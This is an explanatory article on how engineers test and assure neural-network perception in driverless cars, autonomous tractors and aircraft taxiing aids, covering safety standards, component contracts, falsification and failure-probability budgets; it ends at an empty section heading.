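# Testing and assuring machine-learned components in autonomous road vehicles and agricultural machines

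## How safety is normally shown, and what learned components change

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck, tractor or other machine that drives without a person at the controls. Its automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to turning the wheels. Programmers wrote some of that software line by line, but other parts, such as a neural network that finds people in camera images, got their behaviour from training. To train that network, engineers collected images, marked the people in them, and ran an algorithm that adjusted the network's internal numbers until its output matched the marks. A learned component is a trained part together with the surrounding processing the machine needs to use its output.

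Safety engineers have long experience in showing that brakes, steering and ordinary software are safe enough. Most of their methods start from a written specification of what each part must do. Nobody has a complete specification for a neural network that detects people, and this causes much of the difficulty in judging whether autonomous machines are safe.

Driverless taxis have far more operating experience than driverless tractors. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, was running driverless taxis in 14 US cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and had roughly 4,000 cars in October (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). State data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant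 His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) describes how Quint Pottinger of Kentucky planted his crop that spring with a small tractor and a driverless retrofit kit, though his combine harvester still has a driver. He checked the tractor's cameras and started it by 6 a.m., and it planted until around midnight.

Each machine has an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which its makers intend it to work, such as road type, speed, weather and light. The taxi's domain includes city traffic, with cyclists, roadworks and police officers giving hand signals. The tractor works slowly in a field with few people, but also in dust and for hours after dark. A hazard is a state of the machine that can lead to harm. One hazard for both machines is moving towards a person they have not detected.

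### Divide, test, integrate

Engineers conventionally start by listing the hazards and judging how severe and how likely the harm from each would be. They write a safety requirement for each hazard that matters, then split each requirement into smaller ones for individual components. They test each component against its requirements, then assemble the machine and test the whole.

Suppose the hazard is that a tractor keeps moving after somebody has pressed the stop button. The engineers require it to halt within 3 metres from a working speed of 3 metres per second. They allow the control unit 0.2 seconds to pass on the command, during which the tractor covers 0.6 metres, leaving 2.4 metres for braking. Braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the deceleration, so the brakes must deliver a deceleration of at least 9/4.8, or about 1.9 metres per second squared. One team can now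 time the control unit on a bench while another tests the brakes on a rig, both without a tractor. If both parts meet their figures, the tractor should stop within 3 metres. The engineers then run it on a test track to check for anything they left out of the calculation, such as loose soil or the weight of the planter.

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, sets out the same process formally. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) traced its steps from hazards to top-level safety goals, then to functional and technical requirements, and finally to hardware and software requirements. Engineers rate the risk of each hazard from A (lowest) to D (highest), and a higher rating requires stricter methods. The software part alone lists 83 methods, including coding guidelines, design checks and several types of unit test.

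Engineers usually draw the development process as a V. They refine the requirements down the left arm until each unit's design is detailed enough to code, as *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes. They then work up the right arm, testing the units, larger assemblies and finally the complete system. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument that the machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers do not have to measure how often their software fails. Salay and Czarnecki spell out the premise that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

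Brakes suit this method because instruments can measure the required performance, and because physics makes results between the tested conditions predictable. A brake that performs well at 20 and at 40 kilometres per hour will not behave unexpectedly at 30. The traditional approval tests listed in the International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) are mostly of this type. They include tests of wet grip for tyres and of high-speed effectiveness and heat for brakes, all done on benches and test tracks.

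Hand-written code is not smooth in this way, since one wrong character can make the result wrong for a single input and no other, but people can read it. The autonomous tractor that John Deere (2022) announced continuously checks its position against a geofence, a virtual boundary around the field. An engineer can specify such a check in one line: stop if the measured position lies outside the boundary. This rule covers every position on Earth. A reviewer can compare the code with the rule branch by branch, and a tester can pick points inside, outside and exactly on the boundary.

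### What a learned component lacks

The same tractor has to detect obstacles. In the 2022 design, six pairs of stereo cameras feed a deep neural network that classifies each pixel in about 100 milliseconds, and the tractor continues or stops based on the result. The conventional method works for the timing. At 3 metres per second, the tractor travels 30 centimetres while the network runs, and engineers can specify a limit for that distance and measure it. The method is harder to apply to whether the network has classified the pixels correctly.

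Salay and Czarnecki ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" People recognise one another easily, but they cannot write down conditions that separate a person from everything else in view. Rules capture only part of the category, so developers use training to supply the rest from examples. Regulators of ordinary cars never had to face this problem. They approve the vehicle and license the driver separately, as the International Transport Forum notes. Driving examiners do not ask candidates to define a pedestrian, and a licence rests on trust that somebody who performed well in the tests is a safe enough driver.

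The training images cannot replace a specification, because they define the correct output only for the cases they include, and those may not resemble a field at dusk. The geofence rule, by contrast, covers an unlimited number of cases that nobody will ever try. Successful training does not verify the model either, because it shows only that the model is correct on its own training set, as far as the model and the learning algorithm allow.

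A reviewer cannot fall back on reading the design, because a neural network stores what it has learned in a large number of numerical weights. Someone who inspects them one by one learns almost nothing about how the network would classify a crouching child. This loss matters because, as Salay and Czarnecki observe, every human is an expert on pedestrians, so a reviewer who could follow the network's logic would notice bad logic even without a specification.

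They also estimated how much of ISO 26262's toolbox survives. They separated verification methods, which check a design against the requirements it came from, from testing methods. For each group they computed

S = Σ(C × R) / ΣR

where R is 2 for a method that the standard highly recommends and 1 for one that it recommends, and C is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 if it does not. They then averaged S over the four risk ratings.

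| Component | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable design | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, unreadable design | 0.26 | 0.97 |

These scores count methods and do not measure how many dangerous errors each lost method would have caught. Each row also describes a component with only one of the two problems, whereas a pedestrian detector has both.

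Inputs unlike the training data cause further trouble. Engineers can test a brake at two speeds and trust it at the speeds between, but they can't assume the same of a network between two test images, let alone beyond the range of its training images. The network may have learned to rely on details that merely happened to appear with people in those images. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the data may include few of them. Conditions also change over time. A network trained only on images of bare soil in April will later face standing maize. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki called these problems unsolved in general. In their 2026 survey of learned driving systems, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues still describe behaviour under such shifts, and in rare but safety-critical scenarios, as a growing focus of research.

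*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports the view that engineers cannot fully verify a perception system that they cannot fully specify, so testing it remains incomplete in general. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) had already recommended relaxing the standard's demand for a complete specification where a function depends on perception. Engineers can still set partial requirements. For instance, they can require that a detector's output stay the same when an image darkens slightly, even though they cannot define what a person looks like.

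### Faults and insufficiencies

A tractor may drive towards a person because a camera cable has snapped or a programmer made a mistake. Engineers call this a fault, meaning that something has broken or does not work as designed. They call it an insufficiency when the cameras, computer and program all work as built but the network labels a person crouching in tall grass as vegetation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives another example of an insufficiency, a sensor that cannot detect an obstacle in certain light.

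ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) distinguishes in its scope between insufficiencies of performance and of specification. A network that misses a crouching person has a performance insufficiency. If the developers required a tractor to stop for people standing in its path but never considered someone lying under a jammed planter, the specification is insufficient, and a component that meets it perfectly is still dangerous.

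Testers have to look for the two kinds of failure in different ways. A self-test can detect a dead camera, and a bench test can reproduce the failure repeatedly. An insufficiency stays hidden until its triggering conditions occur together, for example low sun, dust and an unusual posture, and the tester has to find that combination first. Learned components can also make the two kinds of failure hard to tell apart. If workers mislabel a batch of training images, the cause is a mistake in development, but the result is that the system misses a person while every part runs normally.

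Five standards divide up this ground:

- ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise from faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from insufficiencies in road vehicles, where safety depends on complex sensors and the processing behind them.
- ISO/PAS 8800, or ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in road vehicles, including both wrong outputs and hardware errors.
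- ISO 25119 covers the safety-related parts of control systems in tractors and other agricultural machines.
- ISO 18497 covers the safety of agricultural machines that work partly or wholly on their own.

The three road-vehicle standards work together. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes a process in which engineers first decide which parts of a system ISO 26262 can handle as it stands, then apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI parts. ISO 21448 leaves out airbags and stability control because engineers already have trusted ways to check them.

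### Modular and end-to-end designs

How far engineers can divide a machine into parts and test each one depends on its architecture. A modular driving system splits the task into four stages. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, for example a cyclist 12 metres ahead and moving left. Prediction estimates where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering, throttle and braking. The clauses of ISO 21448 follow a similar division, verifying sensing, planning and actuation separately before the integrated system.

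Deere's tractor uses a simple modular chain. A Deere manager explained in DTN's *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (2023) that the company labels pixels as ground, dirt, sky, tree and so on. When the video processor detects something in front, it sends a stop request and the tractor stops. Because the tractor stops for every obstacle, it has little need for prediction. The later tillage kit (John Deere, 2025) has 16 cameras, which cover both the tractor and the towed implement.

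Modular systems appeal to testers because each module has a clear job and its failures are fairly easy to interpret. Guan and colleagues agree, but find the interfaces between modules brittle. Developers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and the list of objects passed to the planner may leave out information that was in the camera image.

An end-to-end system has few or none of those fixed interfaces. Its developers train it as a whole, from sensor input to planned motion. Wayve trains a single network for the entire driving task, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, and Tesla has replaced its modular code with an end-to-end design. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the modular approach had been much easier to debug but that putting human values into code had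 proved very hard. Harder debugging is a drawback for safety assessment.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that end-to-end learning is displacing modular designs as the industry's main strategy. But its near-term case concerns supervised systems, in which a human watches the road and can step in, so it offers little help to anyone who must show that a driverless car is safe.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the hybrid model used in its taxis. The model's parts learn together, with error signals passing back through all of them during training, but it also produces readable intermediate outputs such as objects and elements of the road layout. Waymo has moved from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models, but its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects pure end-to-end designs as black boxes.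 Waymo has a commercial interest in that comparison. It also runs a separate layer that checks each planned path. Testers can check the model's readable outputs, but even a correct list of objects does not account for all the information behind a planned path, because the parts also exchange embeddings, which are learned numerical codes with no plain meaning.

Guan and colleagues call the term "end-to-end" overloaded and apply it to systems that are trained jointly but keep detection, tracking and prediction as distinct tasks. The label alone is therefore not enough for an assessor, who also needs to know which intermediate outputs a given machine produces and whether its planned motion depends on them.

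## Deciding which parts can be tested separately

Deere's tractor stops whenever its detector reports an obstacle. Suppose a tractor of this kind halts within 3 metres of receiving a stop command. If its detector reports every person standing in its path from at least 4 metres away, the tractor will not hit any of them. Engineers can measure the stopping distance on a test track by sending stop commands by hand, with the detector's neural network switched off, and another team can test the detector without a tractor.

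The tractor's detector needs a contract, which states what a component guarantees if stated assumptions about its inputs and surroundings hold. This contract might assume daylight, a clean lens and a person who stands still. It would not cover someone who walks towards the tractor, because 4 metres may then be too short. Engineers can use contracts to combine test results from separate parts into a claim about the whole machine, but only under conditions that learned components often fail to meet.

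### The assume-guarantee rule

Call the safety property P, for example that the tractor never hits a standing person. Call the learned component and its sensors M2, the rest of the machine M1, and the property that M2's output must have A. The assume-guarantee rule is then:

- If M1 satisfies P whenever A holds,
- and M2 satisfies A,
- then M1 and M2 together satisfy P.

Computer scientists write this as "if ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M1 ∥ M2 ⟨P⟩", where "true" means no assumption.

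The rule follows from logic, but its conditions are hard to meet. A has to cover everything M1 takes from M2. If the planner also reads the detector's confidence scores, a contract about positions alone is incomplete. M2 has to satisfy A in every situation the machine will meet, but a test set only samples some of them. Engineers also have to make A strict enough to keep the rest of the machine safe, without demanding something no network can achieve, such as perfect detection.

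### Deriving the assumption from the rest of the machine

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate A instead of guessing it. They study an experimental system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line, and a controller steers by those estimates. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it. Lane keeping in a car and row following in a tractor have much the same structure.

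The method leaves the network out of the analysis:

1. Engineers model the controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite set of states. In the simplest version the aircraft is left of the line, near it or right of it, and it heads left, straight or right. The network therefore has nine possible outputs, to which the controller responds by going straight, turning left or turning right.
2. They add an error state, which the model enters when the aircraft breaks either limit.
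3. They let the estimates take any value at every step, however wrong.
4. An algorithm finds every sequence at the interface that can end in the error state. If the same sequence could end either safely or in error, the algorithm counts it as an error.
5. The algorithm removes those sequences. The rest form the weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition on the network that still keeps the aircraft safe.

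Păsăreanu's slides, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe an optimistic analysis that comes before this pessimistic one. Engineers run the model with perfect perception estimates and fix any errors in the controller. The taxiing system showed no errors in this analysis, so all the remaining danger in the model came from perception.

The assumptions were much smaller than the models. For the simplest model, which had 99 states, the algorithm produced an assumption with 7 states. The researchers then divided the distance from the line into 101 bands, which gave the network 303 possible outputs and the model 92,709 states. The assumption for this larger model had 301 states and took about 82 seconds to compute. The network's size made no difference because the analysis did not use its internal structure.

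The researchers also extracted requirements for single images from a version of the assumption that refers to both the true and the estimated position. If the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and heading further right, the only acceptable estimates are the three, out of nine possible, that make the controller turn left. If the aircraft is near the line and heading straight, all nine are acceptable for that one step, since a single wrong turn cannot take it off the taxiway.

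These requirements allow some incorrect estimates. The paper's appendix lists how often a network gave each estimate for each true position, based on 11,108 images. For an aircraft on the right and heading right, the network gets the position right 60.2% of the time and the heading 51.6%. If the two errors are independent, as in the paper's probabilistic model, both estimates are right in about 31% of images, but the output is acceptable in about 74%. An ordinary accuracy test would count many harmless errors as failures. Even so, the outputs for about a quarter of the images in that position would lead the modelled aircraft to break a limit, so this network does not satisfy the assumption.

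The researchers consider it infeasible to prove that a network satisfies the assumption, because the proof would need a mathematical model of the camera, the weather and the light as well as the network. They instead propose using the assumption to test and train networks, or in a monitor that stops the aircraft when the estimates violate it. The monitor makes the modelled system safe, but over long runs the probability that the estimates would violate the assumption approached 1. This probability rose more slowly for the more accurate of two networks, so with a monitor, the network's accuracy affects how often the aircraft has to stop.

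Other researchers start from the network's recorded behaviour. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a perception contract, which is a stand-in for the network. The stand-in must include every output the real network could produce, at least in a relevant part of the environment, and the machine must stay safe when the stand-in replaces the network. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) treats the weakest assumption as a similar tool.

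The stand-in may not include everything the network does. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises an earlier approximation of this type for relying on measured precision, with no formal bound on how often the network's real output falls outside the approximation. Even a rigorous proof about the stand-in may therefore not apply to the network in conditions missing from the data, such as a foggy morning.

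### Searching where the learned part matters

Engineers can also use the division between M1 and M2 to look for failures. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) studied a simulated car with automatic emergency braking as it approached a stationary vehicle at up to 40 miles per hour from up to 60 metres away. Radar measured the distance within 30 metres, and beyond that the car relied on a neural network that classified camera images. There are 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, too many to search them all.

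The researchers replaced the network with an imaginary one that is always right and mapped the combinations of speed and distance at which the car still crashed, then did the same with one that is always wrong. A better network will not help at combinations where the car crashes even with perfect classification, and the network's errors do not matter for this hazard if the car stops safely even with constant misclassification. The researchers searched only the remaining combinations, which they call the region of uncertainty, where the outcome depends on the network.

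They generated road images for that region, varying the other car's position and the brightness, and looked for images that the network misclassified. They then used these in the full simulation to see whether the car crashed. AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, missed some cars in the middle of the road in dim images. At 25 miles per hour, a miss at 40 metres caused a crash, but a miss at 45 metres did not. In another case, the simulated car crashed at 27 miles per hour from 45 metres, but avoided the crash when the researchers moved the vehicle in front to one side, where the network recognised it.

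A second network, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away. This had no effect on braking because the radar covered that distance, though the error would look alarming in a component test. By contrast, a network trained to spot cows on a simulated road reached 95% accuracy on its validation images, but most of the misclassified images that the researchers tried led to a collision.

The search can find failures but cannot prove that none remain. It also treats the always-wrong network as the worst case, which is not always true. A detector that detects a person, loses them and detects them again might make a controller brake and accelerate in a way that never detecting them would not. Păsăreanu and colleagues' analysis covers such mixtures because it allows any estimate at every step, but it needs a complete model of the controller and the motion, while Dreossi and colleagues need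 only a simulator.

### Adding up probabilities

Real networks make mistakes, so a contract that must always hold is of limited use. A probabilistic contract states how often the guarantee holds. If one contract holds with probability at least p1 and another with probability at least p2, both hold together with probability at least

p1 + p2 − 1

By the union bound, the probability that at least one component breaks its contract is no more than the sum of the components' individual probabilities of doing so. For example, if perception meets its contract in 99.9% of journeys and the brakes meet theirs in 99%, both meet their contracts in at least 98.9%. The bound holds even when failures are not independent, such as when the same rain affects the camera and the brakes.

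*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines contracts in this way, using evidence from simulations, formal proofs and stated assumptions. The tool also multiplies the statistical confidence of the separate results, which requires the evidence for each contract to come from independent work. The example is again emergency braking, with a simulated car that takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does the same if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate whatever the camera reports.

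That argument covered 35% of the simulated situations without any testing, so the researchers could spend all eight hours of simulation on the other 65%. They established with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the whole system for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55% at the same confidence. Combining the argument with simulation took only 15 minutes to beat that eight-hour result.

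The gain is real, but the example leaves out the hardest problem, which is that a trained network's errors depend on the image. It models the camera's output as the true distance plus a little random noise. The example also assumes the sensor guarantees and the braking performance, and a bound of 94.59% still allows failure in about one case in 18. Writing the proofs is becoming faster, however. The researchers wrote the proofs for the braking example by hand, which took significant time. For a drone example of similar complexity, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes, and a proof checker confirmed them.

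Adding up probabilities can also produce a result with no content. Suppose component tests show that a tractor's detector fails on at most 1 frame in 10,000. At 10 frames a second, an hour's work contains 36,000 frames. The union bound adds the probabilities:

36,000 × 1/10,000 = 3.6

Multiplying the permitted failure rate of 0.0001 per frame by the hour's 36,000 frames gives an upper bound of 3.6 on the probability of at least one failure. This bound is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Even if the frames are independent, the probability of at least one failure at the permitted rate is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^36,000, or about 97%.

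The contract limits the average error rate per frame, but the danger comes mainly from consecutive misses. At 3 metres per second, the tractor moves 30 centimetres between frames, so one missed frame rarely matters. If the detector misses the same person in 36 consecutive frames, the tractor travels almost 11 metres. An average of 3.6 failures an hour could mean a few scattered misses every hour or one run of 36 every ten hours. The error rate per frame is the same in both cases, but only the long run is likely to kill someone. Frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so their errors tend to cluster. A more useful contract would limit how long the detector can miss a person within stopping range. To check this, testers would need continuous recordings instead of shuffled single images.

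An average can mislead in another way, by mixing situations. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, returned to TaxiNet and separated its bright images from its dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. The researchers then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the line over 40 steps, given at least a 90% chance that it started on the line and pointing straight:

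| Light | Worst-case probability of straying |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times the true figure for a bright taxiway and just over half the true figure for a dark one. A tractor that works from early morning until midnight needs either a separate contract for darkness or a rule that stops it at dusk.

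### What makes a part inseparable

Engineers learn little about the whole machine from testing a part on its own if the part has no stable interface, was trained jointly with neighbouring parts, receives inputs that depend on the vehicle's own actions, or relies on another part that is later retrained.

An interface is stable when both sides share a fixed meaning for its outputs. "Person, 12 metres ahead" has a fixed meaning, but a list of several hundred learned numbers does not, so nobody can write A for it. Similar problems arise when the parts' responsibilities are not clearly divided. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes an image-captioning system whose language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. The object recogniser had also wrongly listed a computer. When both parts make errors, it is hard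 to tell which one to repair.

Parts that are trained together can adapt to each other's behaviour. If a detector always places cyclists half a metre too far away, the planner can learn to leave extra room. The detector then fails a component test although the car drives well. If engineers replace it with an accurate detector, the car may drive worse, because the planner still corrects for the old error.

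Almost every driving system has inputs that depend on its own actions. TaxiNet's estimates are used to steer the aircraft, and the aircraft's position determines the next image. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that the network identifies the aircraft's position correctly 96% of the time near the centre line, 60% on the right and 32% on the left. A few bad estimates can therefore move the aircraft to where further bad estimates are more likely. An offline test with mostly central images would miss this. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes more generally that perception error often varies with the state of the system. A contract can allow for this by setting error limits for each position, as long as the tests include the positions that the machine reaches after its own mistakes.

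Retraining one part of a system can invalidate earlier test results, even when the new version of that part is better. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied a system in which one model estimates depth from a pair of cameras and other models use its estimates to find cars and pedestrians. They reduced the depth model's average error from 1.28 to 1.21 and retrained the detectors to match, but the car-detection score fell from 39.91 to 38.75 with one of the two detector designs they tried. The new depth model was more accurate nearby but less accurate far away, where most of the cars were.

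The same design's score for pedestrians within 20 metres fell further, from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the depth estimates at that range had improved. The researchers traced this to the detector's training data, which included distant pedestrians whose shapes had become noisier. When they trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the new depth model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20. A contract with separate error limits for near and far objects would have revealed the loss of accuracy at a distance, but not the lower score for nearby pedestrians. Engineers therefore have to retest the parts that use a depth model's output after changing the model.

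### Modular and end-to-end designs

The same four problems affect the main types of driving system differently:

| Problem | Modular | Jointly trained, with readable outputs | End-to-end, without readable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stable interface | Engineers can define one and keep it fixed | Partly: learned codes pass alongside the readable outputs | Only the planned motion has a fixed meaning |
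| Joint training | Absent if teams train the modules separately | Present | Present |
| Inputs depend on the vehicle's actions | Present | Present | Present |
| Retraining beneath another part | Occurs when a team updates one module | An update can change every part | An update can change the whole network |

Waymo's model belongs in the middle column. Testers can measure how well it detects cyclists and use the result to find faults, but they cannot use it as A in the assume-guarantee rule because the model's parts also exchange embeddings.

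One argument for testable interfaces is that they reduce retesting. Vin and colleagues observe that any change to a system invalidates earlier tests of it as a whole, while contracts limit retesting to the parts that changed. Wu and colleagues' results weaken this argument for learned parts, but a contract can still save engineers from retesting the brakes and the controller. Interfaces also let engineers design for known errors. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) found critical gaps in the understanding of how safe and robust it is to control a machine end to end from images. It proposed a virtual sensor, which learns to estimate the machine's position and a limit on the error in that estimate, and a controller that tolerates errors up to that limit. Under certain smoothness assumptions, the guarantee holds near the training data, so it does not cover conditions missing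 from that data.

The case for end-to-end training is that an interface can be easy to test and still be the wrong one, because it loses information and because detection scores matter little for planning, as Guan and colleagues argued. In the taxiing example, only 31% of the outputs in one position were correct, but 74% were good enough. End-to-end training can aim directly at good driving. Wu and colleagues accept that passing error signals back from later models can fix some of the failures they found, but not all, because the later tasks may conflict. Training also improves average results, but a safety contract must hold in rare cases too.

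This reasoning alone doesn't show that either design is safer on the road, but the choice between them changes where the evidence must come from. The developer of an end-to-end system has fewer contracts to rely on, so it has to learn more from driving the complete machine and repeat more of that work after each update. Waymo, with more than 200 million driverless miles, could do this more easily than a tractor maker whose machines work for a few weeks each season. For the tractor, a simple chain in which every detection leads to a stop also lets engineers write A in a sentence.

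Even a vehicle driven by an end-to-end network has parts that engineers can test separately, including its brakes, steering, camera hardware and computing speed. They can also treat the whole network as one component whose output is the planned path. They could then require that the path never crosses occupied space, and use track tests to measure how closely the vehicle follows a given path. To check the network against this requirement, testers need an independent record of which space was occupied. Recorded video can supply this only while the planned path stays close to the route the recording vehicle took. Once the network chooses a different route, the recording no longer shows what its cameras would have seen.

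## Turning a vehicle-level safety target into a requirement on the learned part

A contract for a person detector has to state how often the detector may miss somebody. Engineers can derive this figure from the accident rate they will accept for the whole machine. They divide that rate among the hazards, then divide each hazard's share among the parts that could cause it, until they reach a number they can check by testing the detector on images.

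### From an accident rate to a failure probability

Regulators largely let manufacturers choose the numerical safety target for the vehicle. UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to show that their systems pose "no unreasonable risk" (UN News, June 2026). According to a March session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

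Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW set its target for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour while the driver looks away. The system has to cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do in the same conditions, with a safety margin. In a worked example with illustrative numbers, they assume that human drivers cause 10 deaths per billion hours of such driving, and they allow one particular hazard to cause one death in the same number of hours.

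In that hazard, the car ahead steers around a vehicle standing partly in the lane, and the automated car fails to react. The death rate is a product of four factors:

deaths per hour = encounters per hour × P(no reaction) × P(collision if no reaction) × P(death if collision)

The example assumes one encounter every 50 hours, a certain collision if the car does not react, and a death in one collision out of ten. The permitted probability of not reacting is then

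0.000000001 / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 0.0000005

or 1 in 2 million encounters. The result is only as good as the estimates behind it. If encounters came every 5 hours instead of every 50, the limit would fall to 1 in 20 million. A tractor maker would have to estimate how often people stand in front of a working tractor.

Some hazards are rare enough to need no requirement. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree falls between the automated car and the one ahead about 6 times in a billion hours, and they accept that risk even if the car never reacts. If the permitted probability looks unattainable, engineers can change the product, as in another example where they drop automatic lane changes.

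Showing a failure probability of 1 in 2 million takes about 2 million encounters without a failure. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 100 million hours of driving. Werling and colleagues therefore spread the requirement over three sensor channels, each of which is allowed to fail more often than the system as a whole.

### Fault trees and failure budgets

Engineers use a fault tree to divide a permitted failure probability among parts. The unwanted event is at the top, with its causes below. An OR gate joins causes that can each produce the event alone, and their probabilities roughly add up if they are rare. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent.

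Suppose the safety target allows a tractor to fail to stop for a person in at most 10 of 100,000 encounters. The tractor fails to stop if the detector misses the person, the stop command gets lost or the brakes fail, so a fault tree joins these three causes with an OR gate. The engineers might give the detector a failure budget of 8 and the other two parts budgets of 1 each, because the detector is the hardest part to improve. Once they have measured how often each part fails, they can add the results to check the total against the target. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes both the budgeting and the check, and notes that developers may have to retrain a learned component several times before it meets its budget.

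Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that aviation engineers conventionally enter only random hardware failures, such as a broken circuit, into a fault tree. Software does not fail at random, since the same input always gives the same result, and neither does a trained network that has stopped learning. Pai justifies including a network in the tree on the grounds that the images it receives arrive by chance. If a network gives a wrong output for 3% of the images it will receive in use, the next image has a 3% chance of causing a failure. That percentage applies to a particular operational design domain, so the same network would have a different failure probability at a foggier airport.

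Fault trees also treat every event as either happening or not happening. A detector that reports a stationary vehicle late may still give the car time to lose most of its speed, but the tree counts this as a complete failure. Werling and colleagues use fault trees for early estimates and later replace them with simulations that include quantities such as detection distance.

### From a missed sign to a missed frame

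Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, applied the method to a braking aid for taxiing aircraft. A neural network searches camera images for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas, and the system alerts the crew. Pilots also look for the signs themselves, so safety analysts rate a failure of the alert as minor and accept one per 1,000 flight hours.

An earlier fault tree had allotted the detector 4 failures in 10,000 flights. The analysts halved this figure because an average flight passes two signs, and Pai uses the resulting limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

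The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's reaction time of 3 seconds, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20. About 19 metres remain for detection. The aircraft covers that distance in 1.2 seconds, which gives the system 12 frames to find the sign.

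It confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 frames, in any order. Seven misses therefore cause a failure. If the network misses the sign in each frame with probability p, and the frames are independent, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

Each term is the probability of exactly i misses, and C(12, i) is the number of ways to place i misses among 12 frames. The result rises steeply with p:

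| Miss rate per frame | Missed signs in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 0.124 | 2.0 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 |
| 0.20 | 39 |

A miss rate of 0.124 would only just meet the target. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, so the network needs a recall of at least 0.9. The system may miss only 2 signs in 10,000, but the requirement on the network can be looser because the system combines detections from 12 frames. The derivation does not cover false alarms, and Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. Confirming a sign on fewer detections would reduce missed signs but make false alarms more likely.

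Testers then need enough images to measure the miss rate accurately. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds whatever the distribution of the data:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in the measured rate, and δ is the largest acceptable probability that the error exceeds ε. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001, so the formula gives 26,393 independent samples. He calls the bound pessimistic and suggests alternatives such as the normal approximation, which would need about 6,800 samples at a miss rate of 0.1.

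The sample images must be independent, but twelve frames from one approach show almost the same scene, so collecting 26,393 independent images takes roughly as many separate approaches. Testers could instead check the budget directly by counting missed signs, which would take about 34,500 approaches without a miss at the same level of confidence. Testing individual frames therefore saves little under Hoeffding's bound, though it cuts the number of approaches to about a fifth under the normal approximation.

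### When misses come together

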